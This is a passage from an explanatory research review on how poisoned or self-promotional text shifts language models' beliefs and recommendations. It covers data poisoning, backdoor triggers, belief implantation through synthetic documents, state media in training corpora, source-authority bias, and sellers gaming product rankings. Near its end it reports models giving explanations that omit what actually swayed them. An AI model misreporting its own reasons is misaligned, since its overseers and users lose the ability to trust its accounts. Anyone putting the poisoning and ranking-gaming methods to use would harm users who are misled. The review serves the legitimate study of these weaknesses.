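| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest model, added text making up one token in 100,000 raised the preference for the promoted company from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much raised it only to 71.5%. The effect levels off at a gain of about 20 points, so even heavily poisoned models favored the other company in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

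### From rates to numbers of passages

At 0.001%, the gain appears to grow with the size of the model, from 3.0 points to 11.2. But Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the larger models also saw more of the added text. The largest trained on about 52 billion tokens, of which 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short passages. The smallest trained on 2.6 billion, which leaves about 26,000 tokens, or 500 passages. (These are estimates that assume about 50 tokens per passage. There were only 40 different passages for each pair, so the largest model saw each of them about 250 times.)

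The number of added tokens predicts the gain better than the rate does. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% and the 65-million model at 0.01% were each trained on a little under 300,000 added tokens, and they gained 11.1 and 9.5 points. At ten times those rates, both were trained on somewhat under 3 million and gained 17.6 and 18.6 points. The match was less close at between 500,000 and 600,000 tokens, where the 1.3-billion model gained 11.2 points and the 150-million model gained 16.0.

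This matters because commercial corpora are much larger. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a rate of 0.001% would mean 100 million tokens, or about two million short passages. If the effect depends on the number of passages rather than their share of the corpus, 10,000 might still be enough. At the 4% rate, with one passage per page, a pump manufacturer would need about 250,000 crawled pages to reach that number. That is a large campaign for such a company, but a large company whose resellers and partners repeat its slogans could manage it.

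In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

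Evidence that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model doesn't show that 250 web pages can make it believe a company leads its market. A backdoor's trigger is a string that hardly ever appears in clean text, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. A well-known company's name appears in many thousands of documents that describe it in other ways. A backdoor also has to work for only one exact phrase, while a belief about a company has to show up in answers to questions worded in many different ways. The 250 documents were also about 1,700 tokens each, much longer than an average product claim.

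The comparison is closer for a company that almost nobody else writes about. Its name is nearly as rare as a trigger, and the text that follows the name in training data may come only from the company's own pages. This would fit the balance-point argument above, but Souly and colleagues did not test it, and the companies in the preference experiments were all famous.

Later training can also weaken this effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training on clean text alone, the behavior slowly became less reliable. If a company stops publishing a claim, the claim's effect could fade in the same way over successive rounds of training.

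### What remains after instruction tuning

Most users never use a base model, the version before instruction tuning. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, this tuning removed most of the added preference, especially in the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its gain, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At 0.001%, the largest model ended up 2.3 points above its clean counterpart, but with 20 test questions per company pair, a difference of this size could be noise. The 709-million-parameter model even had a smaller gain at 0.1% (0.9 points) than at 0.01% (2.7 points).

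The format of the text also affected how much of the preference remained after tuning. Graf and colleagues wrote the passages for the table as conversations between a user and an assistant, then repeated the test at 0.1% with questions and answers marked only "Q" and "A", and with no labels. Before tuning, all three formats raised the preference by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the remaining gain in the largest model was 2.6 points with the conversations and 2.2 with the marked questions, but with unlabeled text the model scored 0.3 points below the clean model. In the smallest model, unlabeled text left the largest gain, 9.0 points.

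Of the three, unlabeled text is the closest to what organizations publish about themselves, so its result is the most relevant to the pump maker. That result is close to zero in both of the larger models. A page of frequently asked questions might do slightly better than an ordinary "About" page, and is also more likely to pass some quality filters.

Zhang and colleagues found that preferences did survive tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote all the added text as conversations, using the formats of five existing assistants, so their result does not contradict the near-zero figure for plain text. The two groups also used different tuning data. No published test has combined plain promotional prose, little-known companies and a model close in size to today's commercial ones.

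Both groups also measured which of two prepared answers a model assigned a higher probability. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to "Citroen is better than Renault" than to the reverse and still generate an answer saying that the choice depends on the user's needs. The scores therefore show a preference, but finding out whether the model would recommend one brand would require testing its free answers.

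### When the corpus also contains the truth

When an organization publishes claims about itself, the training data usually also contains other accounts of it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied how competing statements affect models that already answered correctly. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a small corpus about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the correct answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other kinds of writing.

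When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The models still mostly avoided the false answer when true and false text were equally common, probably because of what they had learned in the original pretraining. This suggests that if an organization makes a doubtful claim, third-party pages stating the truth can partly offset it, even when the organization has just as many pages of its own.

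These percentages are not comparable with the poison rates above because they are shares of a small corpus that contained only passages about the tested facts. Training on this corpus worsened the models' common-sense reasoning, and after long training on false passages, some of their explanations deteriorated into repetition.

Churina and colleagues report larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialized ones, even with equal exposure. This goes against the expectation that a model's view of obscure subjects is easier to change. However, the specialized facts were textbook knowledge, and none concerned an organization that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The result is a reason not to treat the balance-point argument as settled, but it doesn't test the case of the pump maker.

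### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

Repeating a claim when asked about it directly is the easiest sign of belief to produce in a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also tested whether models use an implanted claim in related tasks and maintain it when challenged. They had another model write 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each and styled as texts such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then took Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model already trained as an assistant, and trained it further on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

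One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that has absorbed this claim should use the higher temperature when it writes software for a smart oven, and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The trained models often passed such tests. They also mostly kept asserting the false claims when Slocum and colleagues told them they had been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against them over four rounds.

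How well this worked depended on how plausible the claim already was to the model. Models firmly adopted subtle technical errors and false claims about recent events. They adopted claims that contradict basic science much less firmly. For example, a model might use a false law of gravity in a physics problem but reject it when asked to find errors in a text.

Self-published claims are usually the kind that training instills easily. If a small manufacturer says it won an industry award, nothing the model has already learned makes this implausible, and other pages are unlikely to contradict it. Such claims resemble the ones that Slocum and colleagues found easiest to instill, which concerned events after the end of the model's training data. The researchers could not distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge, even by looking for a sign of falsehood in the model's internal activity.

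The researchers also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Using more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that required reasoning from the claim. Results were about the same whether the documents featured real authorities, invented ones or none. In this setting, then, a company would gain more from repeating its claim in many kinds of text than from attaching a famous name to it.

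Training began to instill the claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is up to ten times the amount of text that shifted preferences in the largest model of Graf and colleagues, which makes sense because instilling a stable belief is harder than shifting a preference between two names. An outsider would face more difficulty than the document count suggests, because Slocum and colleagues added their documents at the very end of training, where they made up half of the material and no later text could dilute them. Writing the documents cost only about $80 per claim, so the hard part for a company would be getting that many into the corpus.

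### State media as a real case

Governments have published coordinated text about themselves on a large scale for years. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state media from a public corpus to the answers of commercial models. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, with articles from an official study app and newspaper articles based on government scripts. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

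Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Other sites had copied the rest, as news sites copy press releases, so a filter that removed those domains would have missed most of the documents.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose training data included little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted the answers, but less. The effect persisted after instruction tuning in English. As in the experiment on implanted claims, however, the articles were concentrated near the end of training, so the 6,400 figure does not apply to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

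Evidence about commercial models has to be indirect. When Waight and colleagues supplied the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, so they had probably seen them in training. Nine research assistants also compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in both Chinese and English. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China.

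The gap could also arise if ordinary Chinese writers are more favorable to their government than writers in English are. But the pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, those with less press freedom tended to get more favorable answers in their own language than in English. Waight and colleagues think state influence on training data best explains their results as a whole, but acknowledge that no single study proves it.

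They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mostly in one country. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports, for example, that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues write that their argument also applies to companies. A company's slogans and standard press-release paragraphs are consistent, and a small company can easily be the source of most of the little text that exists about it. If 30 pages in a corpus mention the pump maker and 25 are its own or copies of its releases, it accounts for a far larger share of the text about itself than the Chinese government does of the text about its own leaders. But the volume is small, and 25 pages may be barely enough for a model to learn that the company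 exists.

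## Which sources language models prefer to believe

When an answer engine retrieves two passages that disagree, their site names or web addresses can affect which one the model follows. Source preference is a model's tendency to favor information because of its named source, with the content held equal.

### Measuring the effect of a name

A comparison of a real government page with a real forum post would not isolate this tendency. The two differ in style and detail, and the model may already know the facts or the publisher. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, therefore used invented facts and invented sources. They started with 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as where a company has its headquarters. They asked each model about that fact and offered two answers, first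 without naming any sources and then with a source attached to each table. The metric is the change in an answer's probability:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is answer A's share of the probability the model gives to the two answers. In an example with invented numbers, table A places the pump maker's head office in one town and table B places it in another. Without sources, the model gives 0.44 to answer A and 0.36 to answer B, so A's share is 0.44/0.80, or 55%. The researchers then attach a civil registry's name to table A and a social media user's name to table B, and A's share rises to 80%. The source preference is the difference between the two shares, 25 percentage points in favor of the registry. Subtracting the first share removes any leaning toward answer A that the model had before it saw the names. Models also tend to favor a particular position in the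 prompt, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

One study tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All 13 favored a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, government agencies came first and newspapers second, followed by individual people and social media users, whose order varied between models. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

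Schuster and colleagues repeated the test without forcing the models to choose one of the two answers. They added a third option, "Can't be answered", which was reasonable because nothing in the tables could settle the question. Most models still rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 showed the same order of preference among the sources as before.

### An official-sounding name is enough

Schuster and colleagues invented these agencies and newspapers, building their names from templates such as "Civil Registry of" or "The ... Herald" and a fictional place. The models couldn't have learned anything about their track records, so the kind of name must have been enough to change the answers. The students who preferred the American College of Pediatricians to the much larger Academy made a similar mistake. A real civil registry is more likely than an anonymous account to be right about a date of birth,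 so favoring it is sensible, but that reason doesn't apply to an invented registry.

The effect also appears in research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added false documents from invented institutions to the search results for 100 research tasks. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion. Across six combinations of agent software and model, 61.0% of reports adopted the conclusion when the institution sounded highly authoritative, 57.7% when it sounded moderately authoritative and 46.2% when it did not sound authoritative. Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to the institution's name, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8%.

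The document's format mattered even more in the six combinations. False documents written like academic papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. A company that publishes its claims as a "white paper" could therefore gain credibility without adding evidence.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, a 2026 test of four models, more authoritative sources made the models more favorable to clearly false claims but less favorable to claims worded in absolute terms. The World Health Organization was at the top of the authority scale.

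### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overcome the models' preference for government sources. They set a government table against social media sources that gave a different answer, in three arrangements. The number after each arrangement is the average shift in source preference, in percentage points, compared with the same conflict without the repetition or the extra source.

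- Two identical tables from two different users: 33.90
- The same table shown twice, from one user: 30.04
- One table that names two users as its sources: 6.17

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they kept the government's answer, even though two sources again opposed one. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than attributing it to a second user, which added less than 4 points to the effect of repetition alone. A press release that appears on several news sites would have the same advantage if the answer engine retrieved more than one copy.

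In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined this by showing four models one or more news reports, usually from invented outlets, and asking whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
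| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

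The two smaller models accepted far more claims when three outlets printed the same text. Unlike the models in the table experiment, Llama 3.2 did not respond to repetition from a single outlet, though here it judged one claim instead of choosing between two conflicting ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. If other models behave the same way, a company would do better with rewritten versions of its press release than with exact reprints.

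The models accepted claims from famous news agencies no more often than claims from invented outlets. When the text was identical, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims under the famous names, perhaps because three rival agencies would not normally publish the same words. With the note about a shared source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false. All four models generally accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had little information besides the reports.

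*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media and found that repetition specifically raised truth ratings in only one of the models it tested, Gemma-3-4b.

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. They first told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original order of sources. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further, to minimize

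loss = 0.2 × KL(original, no repetition ‖ new, no repetition) + 0.8 × KL(original, no repetition ‖ new, with repetition)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the new model close to the original when nothing is repeated. The second, with four times the weight, trains it to give the same answer when a table appears twice. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, in conflicts between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source (21.5 of 29.6 points). The training examples used only newspapers and individual people, so the remedy carried over to other kinds of source. Its drawback is that it preserves whatever preferences the model started with, including one for official-sounding names.

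### Real names, subjects and credentials

Well-known organizations also have reputations that a model may have picked up in training. To measure their effect, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same content under different real names, and asked which was better. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

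The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health papers but only 19% on computer vision papers. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A sensible reader would also weigh a source by subject, and the results suggest that a company's reputation in one field won't automatically help it in another.

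The models' preferences made less sense when Khan and colleagues replaced the sources' names with credentials such as age or follower count. Some models favored sources with more followers, and others favored those with fewer. Many also treated a source "established in" a given year differently from one described as the equivalent number of "years old". The h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences, was the only credential for which models consistently favored higher numbers.

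Models usually treated a source's name, web address and social media handle alike if they looked similar, but could treat them differently if they didn't. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this reliance on appearance by choosing a name or address that resembles a trusted one.

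The researchers also tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names instead of the articles. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

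The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining corpora for documents that mention both an outlet and "journalistic standards", the quality they had asked about. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. This may be because the count includes criticism as well as praise. So getting the pump maker's name and the word "leading" onto the same pages may not be enough to make a model prefer it as a source.

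### When a preferred site beats a better product

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web to handle 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The models could choose from up to ten results per search. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, as judged by another model that could not see the source. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

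From these comparisons, they calculated a rating β for each site, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, with the average site at zero. The preference score is

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

ν reflects how often a comparison ends in a tie, meaning the model selects both results or neither. For example, a rating of 0.4 with ν = 2 gives τ ≈ 0.10, so the model would select results from that site about 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site.

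All 12 models favored some sites and avoided others in every category. They mostly agreed on which of the four most common sites in each category to favor or avoid. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

A shopper might reasonably prefer a familiar site, since it may offer easier returns or more reliable delivery that the search results don't mention. But the models' preference was often strong enough to outweigh something the user had asked for. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected exactly one. In the median case, the models chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. When the sites were reversed, they chose the worse result 2% of the time,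 and when both sites were neutral, 19%. Being on an avoided site hurt a good result more than being on a preferred site helped a poor one.

Song and colleagues swapped the sources of two results, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged, to confirm that the names themselves mattered. Models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred source. The effect was smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21). For GPT-5.6-Luna, the difference was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. Hiding the source weakened the preference but did not remove it, so other differences between the results also affected the models' choices. When the researchers restored the source in stages, the web address alone accounted for most of the effect.

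Training can produce this kind of preference even when nobody intends it. Song and colleagues trained three smaller models to choose the product that better met a request, using invented shop names. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When the split was even, they chose it about half the time. Training on evenly split examples also removed nearly all of an existing preference for Amazon, which had been chosen 54% to 63% of the time in comparisons with three other marketplaces.

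Missing information makes models rely more on the source. When a request specified a price and the search result didn't show one, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. When the same suitable price was added to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. A lesser-known company could therefore offset some of its disadvantage by stating the facts customers ask for, such as prices, where search results will show them.

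Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price barely changed their preference, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues saw a similar contrast with Amazon sellers, where telling GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. In both studies, giving a model another basis for choosing worked better than telling it to disregard the source.

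### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in the experiments with invented or relabeled sources were small or dated from 2024 and 2025. Results for newer models are mixed. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend one of ten research papers, then swapped the journals, citation counts and author details between high- and low-prestige papers. The recommendation changed in 22–27% of cases for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 33–63% for five small open models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran with default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question.

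When Jinadu and colleagues inflated the credentials of mid-ranking papers, GPT-5.4 and Claude chose those papers slightly less often than chance. This suggests that exaggerated credentials sway newer models less. But Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer Qwen and Llama models. Larger models may have stronger preferences because they have learned more about real publishers and shops.

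Other tests named no source, real or invented. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) had models answer trivia questions in their own words, then added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, switched to the wrong answer on 45–88% of the questions they had got right without the note. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did not become more likely to give the wrong answer. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording the most.

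The size of the effect depends on the wording and the task. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026), models were told that someone had chosen a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question they had first answered correctly. When that person was "a subject expert", GPT-5.4 switched to the wrong answer on 17% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 37%. Across the four models, the rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for "most people". The models also differed in how much a source's stated accuracy affected them. Gemma-4-31B followed a source on 1% of questions when it was described as correct 20% of the time, and on 59% when it was described as correct 90% of the time. Qwen3-32B followed the source on about a quarter of questions in both cases. The models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations.

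### What models say they trust and what they choose

A simpler way to study trust is to ask the model. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight mostly small models choose between ten types of source in scenarios they wrote themselves. Six ranked government first, and all eight ranked anonymous and crowdsourced material last. (Lee reports that seven ranked government first, but in the paper's table DeepSeek narrowly favors international bodies.) No model ranked corporate reports, the category closest to a company's own website, in its top three.

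Models' stated preferences between sources are an unreliable guide to their behavior. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the choices they had measured. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the measured one but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. Khan and colleagues found a similar reversal in GPT-4.1-Mini, which favored accounts with fewer followers when asked directly but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between news stories.

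Models' explanations for their choices can also mislead. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to judge papers only by their technical contribution, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 32% to 13%. But swapping the prestige details changed 42% of recommendations, compared with 44% before the instruction. For the three newer models, the share of changed recommendations rose by about 4 percentage points. A stronger instruction reduced this share in all eight models, but only to 31% overall.

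*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether some of the newest models could identify when a suggestion in the prompt had influenced their answer. When it had, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed its answer to the suggestion in only 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also attributed its answer to the suggestion in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. A company that asks a chatbot why it recommended a competitor may therefore get a plausible answer that leaves out the real reason.

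Even a model that can recognize a false document may use it in an answer. To test research agents, Zhu and colleagues kept only false documents that five models with web search had each identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also powered the agents, which adopted the false conclusion in more than half of their reports after a single such document was added.

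## What a claimed award, partner or endorsement does when a model reads it

A claim about an organization's or product's standing can also sway a model when the source stays the same. Researchers measure this by testing a model on two descriptions that differ only in that claim. If the model chooses a pump maker's products more often once the page says "recommended by leading engineers", the added words must be the cause.

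Early evidence suggested that signs of authority in a text hardly mattered to models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models of the time on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model two passages from real websites that supported opposite answers, then edited the passages on the "yes" side and measured how often the model's answer agreed with them. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or a slightly negative one, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making a passage more relevant, by opening it with a sentence stating which question it was about, raised agreement substantially.

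Later experiments on products and tools found large effects, but they don't directly contradict the earlier result. A model can weigh the arguments in a passage about aspartame, but when two products are nearly identical, it has little besides promotional claims to help it choose. Praise for a product may also count as relevant, because "the best pump for this purpose" directly addresses what the user asked.

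### Superlatives, numbers and names

AI agents often have to choose between software tools, such as two functions that look up the weather, and they choose using descriptions written by the tools' developers. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one description. They ran 258 requests with the tools in both orders and compared how often the model used each tool correctly.

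GPT-4.1 used a tool 4.4 times as often as an otherwise identical one when the description ended with the unsupported claim "This is the most effective function for this purpose." Claims that someone could at least try to check, such as famous names and large user numbers, had much less effect. The ratio was 1.33 for "Trusted by Google", 1.29 for "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" and between 1.09 and 1.42 for recommendations from well-known people in technology.

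Names and numbers had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. However, when the two descriptions were the same, it always chose the tool listed first, so a weak claim may have had some influence but too little to change which tool it chose.

The other extreme was o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It correctly used the tool described as "Trusted by OpenAI" in 76.0% of cases and the unedited one in 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences. But OpenAI was the only name in this round of tests, so o4-mini may instead have favored its own developer.

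### The price of a claim

How often a claim wins between identical products is a poor measure of its strength, because almost anything can break a tie. GPT-4o chose a pair of headphones nearly 100% of the time when its description contained one extra sentence of neutral fact. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore made the product with the claim more expensive until the model chose it only half the time. The claim's price equivalent is

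PE = the smallest premium g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim when that product costs g percent more than the other. Each estimate used six product pairs and eight price premiums from 0 to 26%, with 24 trials per pair at each premium.

For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" offset a price premium of only 0.7%, and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" offset 1.3%. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item, and a claim of first place and 100,000 customers offset 21.4%. The stronger versions changed both the superlative and the number of customers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

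"Recommended by audio experts" produced a gain of 19.8%, although it named no experts. The same sentence on a coffee machine produced a gain of only 1.9%, while an endorsement from the right field produced 21.6%. This fits the earlier finding about relevance and suggests that the pump maker would gain little from an endorsement by someone known for something other than pumps.

In a simple model of choice, the premium equals the claim's effect on choice divided by the AI model's price sensitivity. The expert endorsement produced a premium of only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet, mainly because Claude was highly sensitive to price. At equal prices, it still favored the endorsed product. Buecheler and colleagues published their results in October 2026 but used GPT-4o as their main model, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

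### Invented evidence

The researchers treated the claims as true, so these premiums do not show that the models made a mistake. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested false claims. When a famous skincare brand such as CeraVe competed with an invented brand that had identical specifications, models recommended the invented brand about 4% of the time. This rose to 73% when its description cited a made-up clinical trial, and to 51% when it used social proof such as customer testimonials. The fake trial had about the same effect as 0.17 more stars in the product's rating or a 15% discount. Chu and Hou report that Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) had already shifted recommendations for coffee machines, cameras and books with similar language.

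A further experiment compared the famous brand with nine invented ones. When one invented brand made claims of this kind, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did, the claims no longer distinguished any of them, and the famous brand's share recovered to 94%. But in trials where only some invented brands made the claims, those that didn't received none of the 1,414 recommendations.

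The products in the previous experiments were equally good on paper. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether sellers' claims could promote unsuitable products. For each of 600 shopping requests, they gave a model about 20 candidate products and 22 documents. They then picked three poor choices and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the seller's page for one at a time. Of these poor choices, 97.4% lacked something the user had called essential. The table shows how often these products reached the model's top three.

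| Change to the seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful page) | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Adds awards, adoption and popularity | 42.2% | 28.8% | 71.4% |
| Presents itself as an independent guide | 47.3% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Adds expert- or benchmark-style language | 52.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% |
| Falsely claims to meet the requirement | 44.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
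| Leaves out the product's flaw | 68.9% | 55.3% | 80.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to self-promotion. Its pages still stated the product's flaw, but general praise made Gemma 12 times as likely to put the product in its top three. With Gemma, leaving out the flaw helped the product more than any added claim did, so a seller can mislead a model without writing anything false.

### What researchers have and haven't tested

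The next table sorts the results by type of claim. Ratios come from Faghih and colleagues' tool experiment, percentages are Buecheler and colleagues' price premiums, and gains in points come from Wen and colleagues' product test. "Not tested" means none of the three studies measured it.

| Type of claim | Effect | Effect when another source contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 4.4 to 1 (GPT-4.1) | Not tested |
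| Number of users or customers | 1.3 to 1 (GPT-4.1); 1.3% (GPT-4o) | Not tested |
| Superlative with a number | 12.9% to 21.4% (GPT-4o) | Not tested |
| Award | Not tested alone; +21 to +59 points with popularity claims | Not tested |
| Famous company as a user | 1.3 to 1 (GPT-4.1); 8.6 to 1 (o4-mini) | Not tested |
| Named partner | Not tested alone | Not tested |
| Endorsement by unnamed experts | 19.8% (GPT-4o); 1.6% (Claude Sonnet) | Not tested |
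| Official certification | Not tested alone | +41 to +61 points, mixed with other product requirements |

The effect of partnership claims has not been tested directly, which matters because such claims are common. The closest tested phrase is "Trusted by Google", which means only that Google relies on the tool. The pump maker's claim to work with a university suggests that the university chose the company and perhaps vouches for it. A false claim of this kind could have a larger or smaller effect than the ratios for famous names indicate.

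### Evidence or credulity

A genuine award is evidence of quality, so a model can reasonably prefer an award-winning product. But it would be wrong to give a false or uncheckable award the same weight as a confirmed one.

A direct test would use the same sentence twice, naming the award, the year and the body that granted it. In one version, the grantor's list of winners would include the company, and in the other it would not. The measure would be

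D = P(chosen | claim confirmed) − P(chosen | claim contradicted)

D would be near zero for a credulous model, even if the claim raised both probabilities, and large for a careful one. For an uncheckable claim, D would fall somewhere in between. None of these studies included this test for awards, partners or endorsements.

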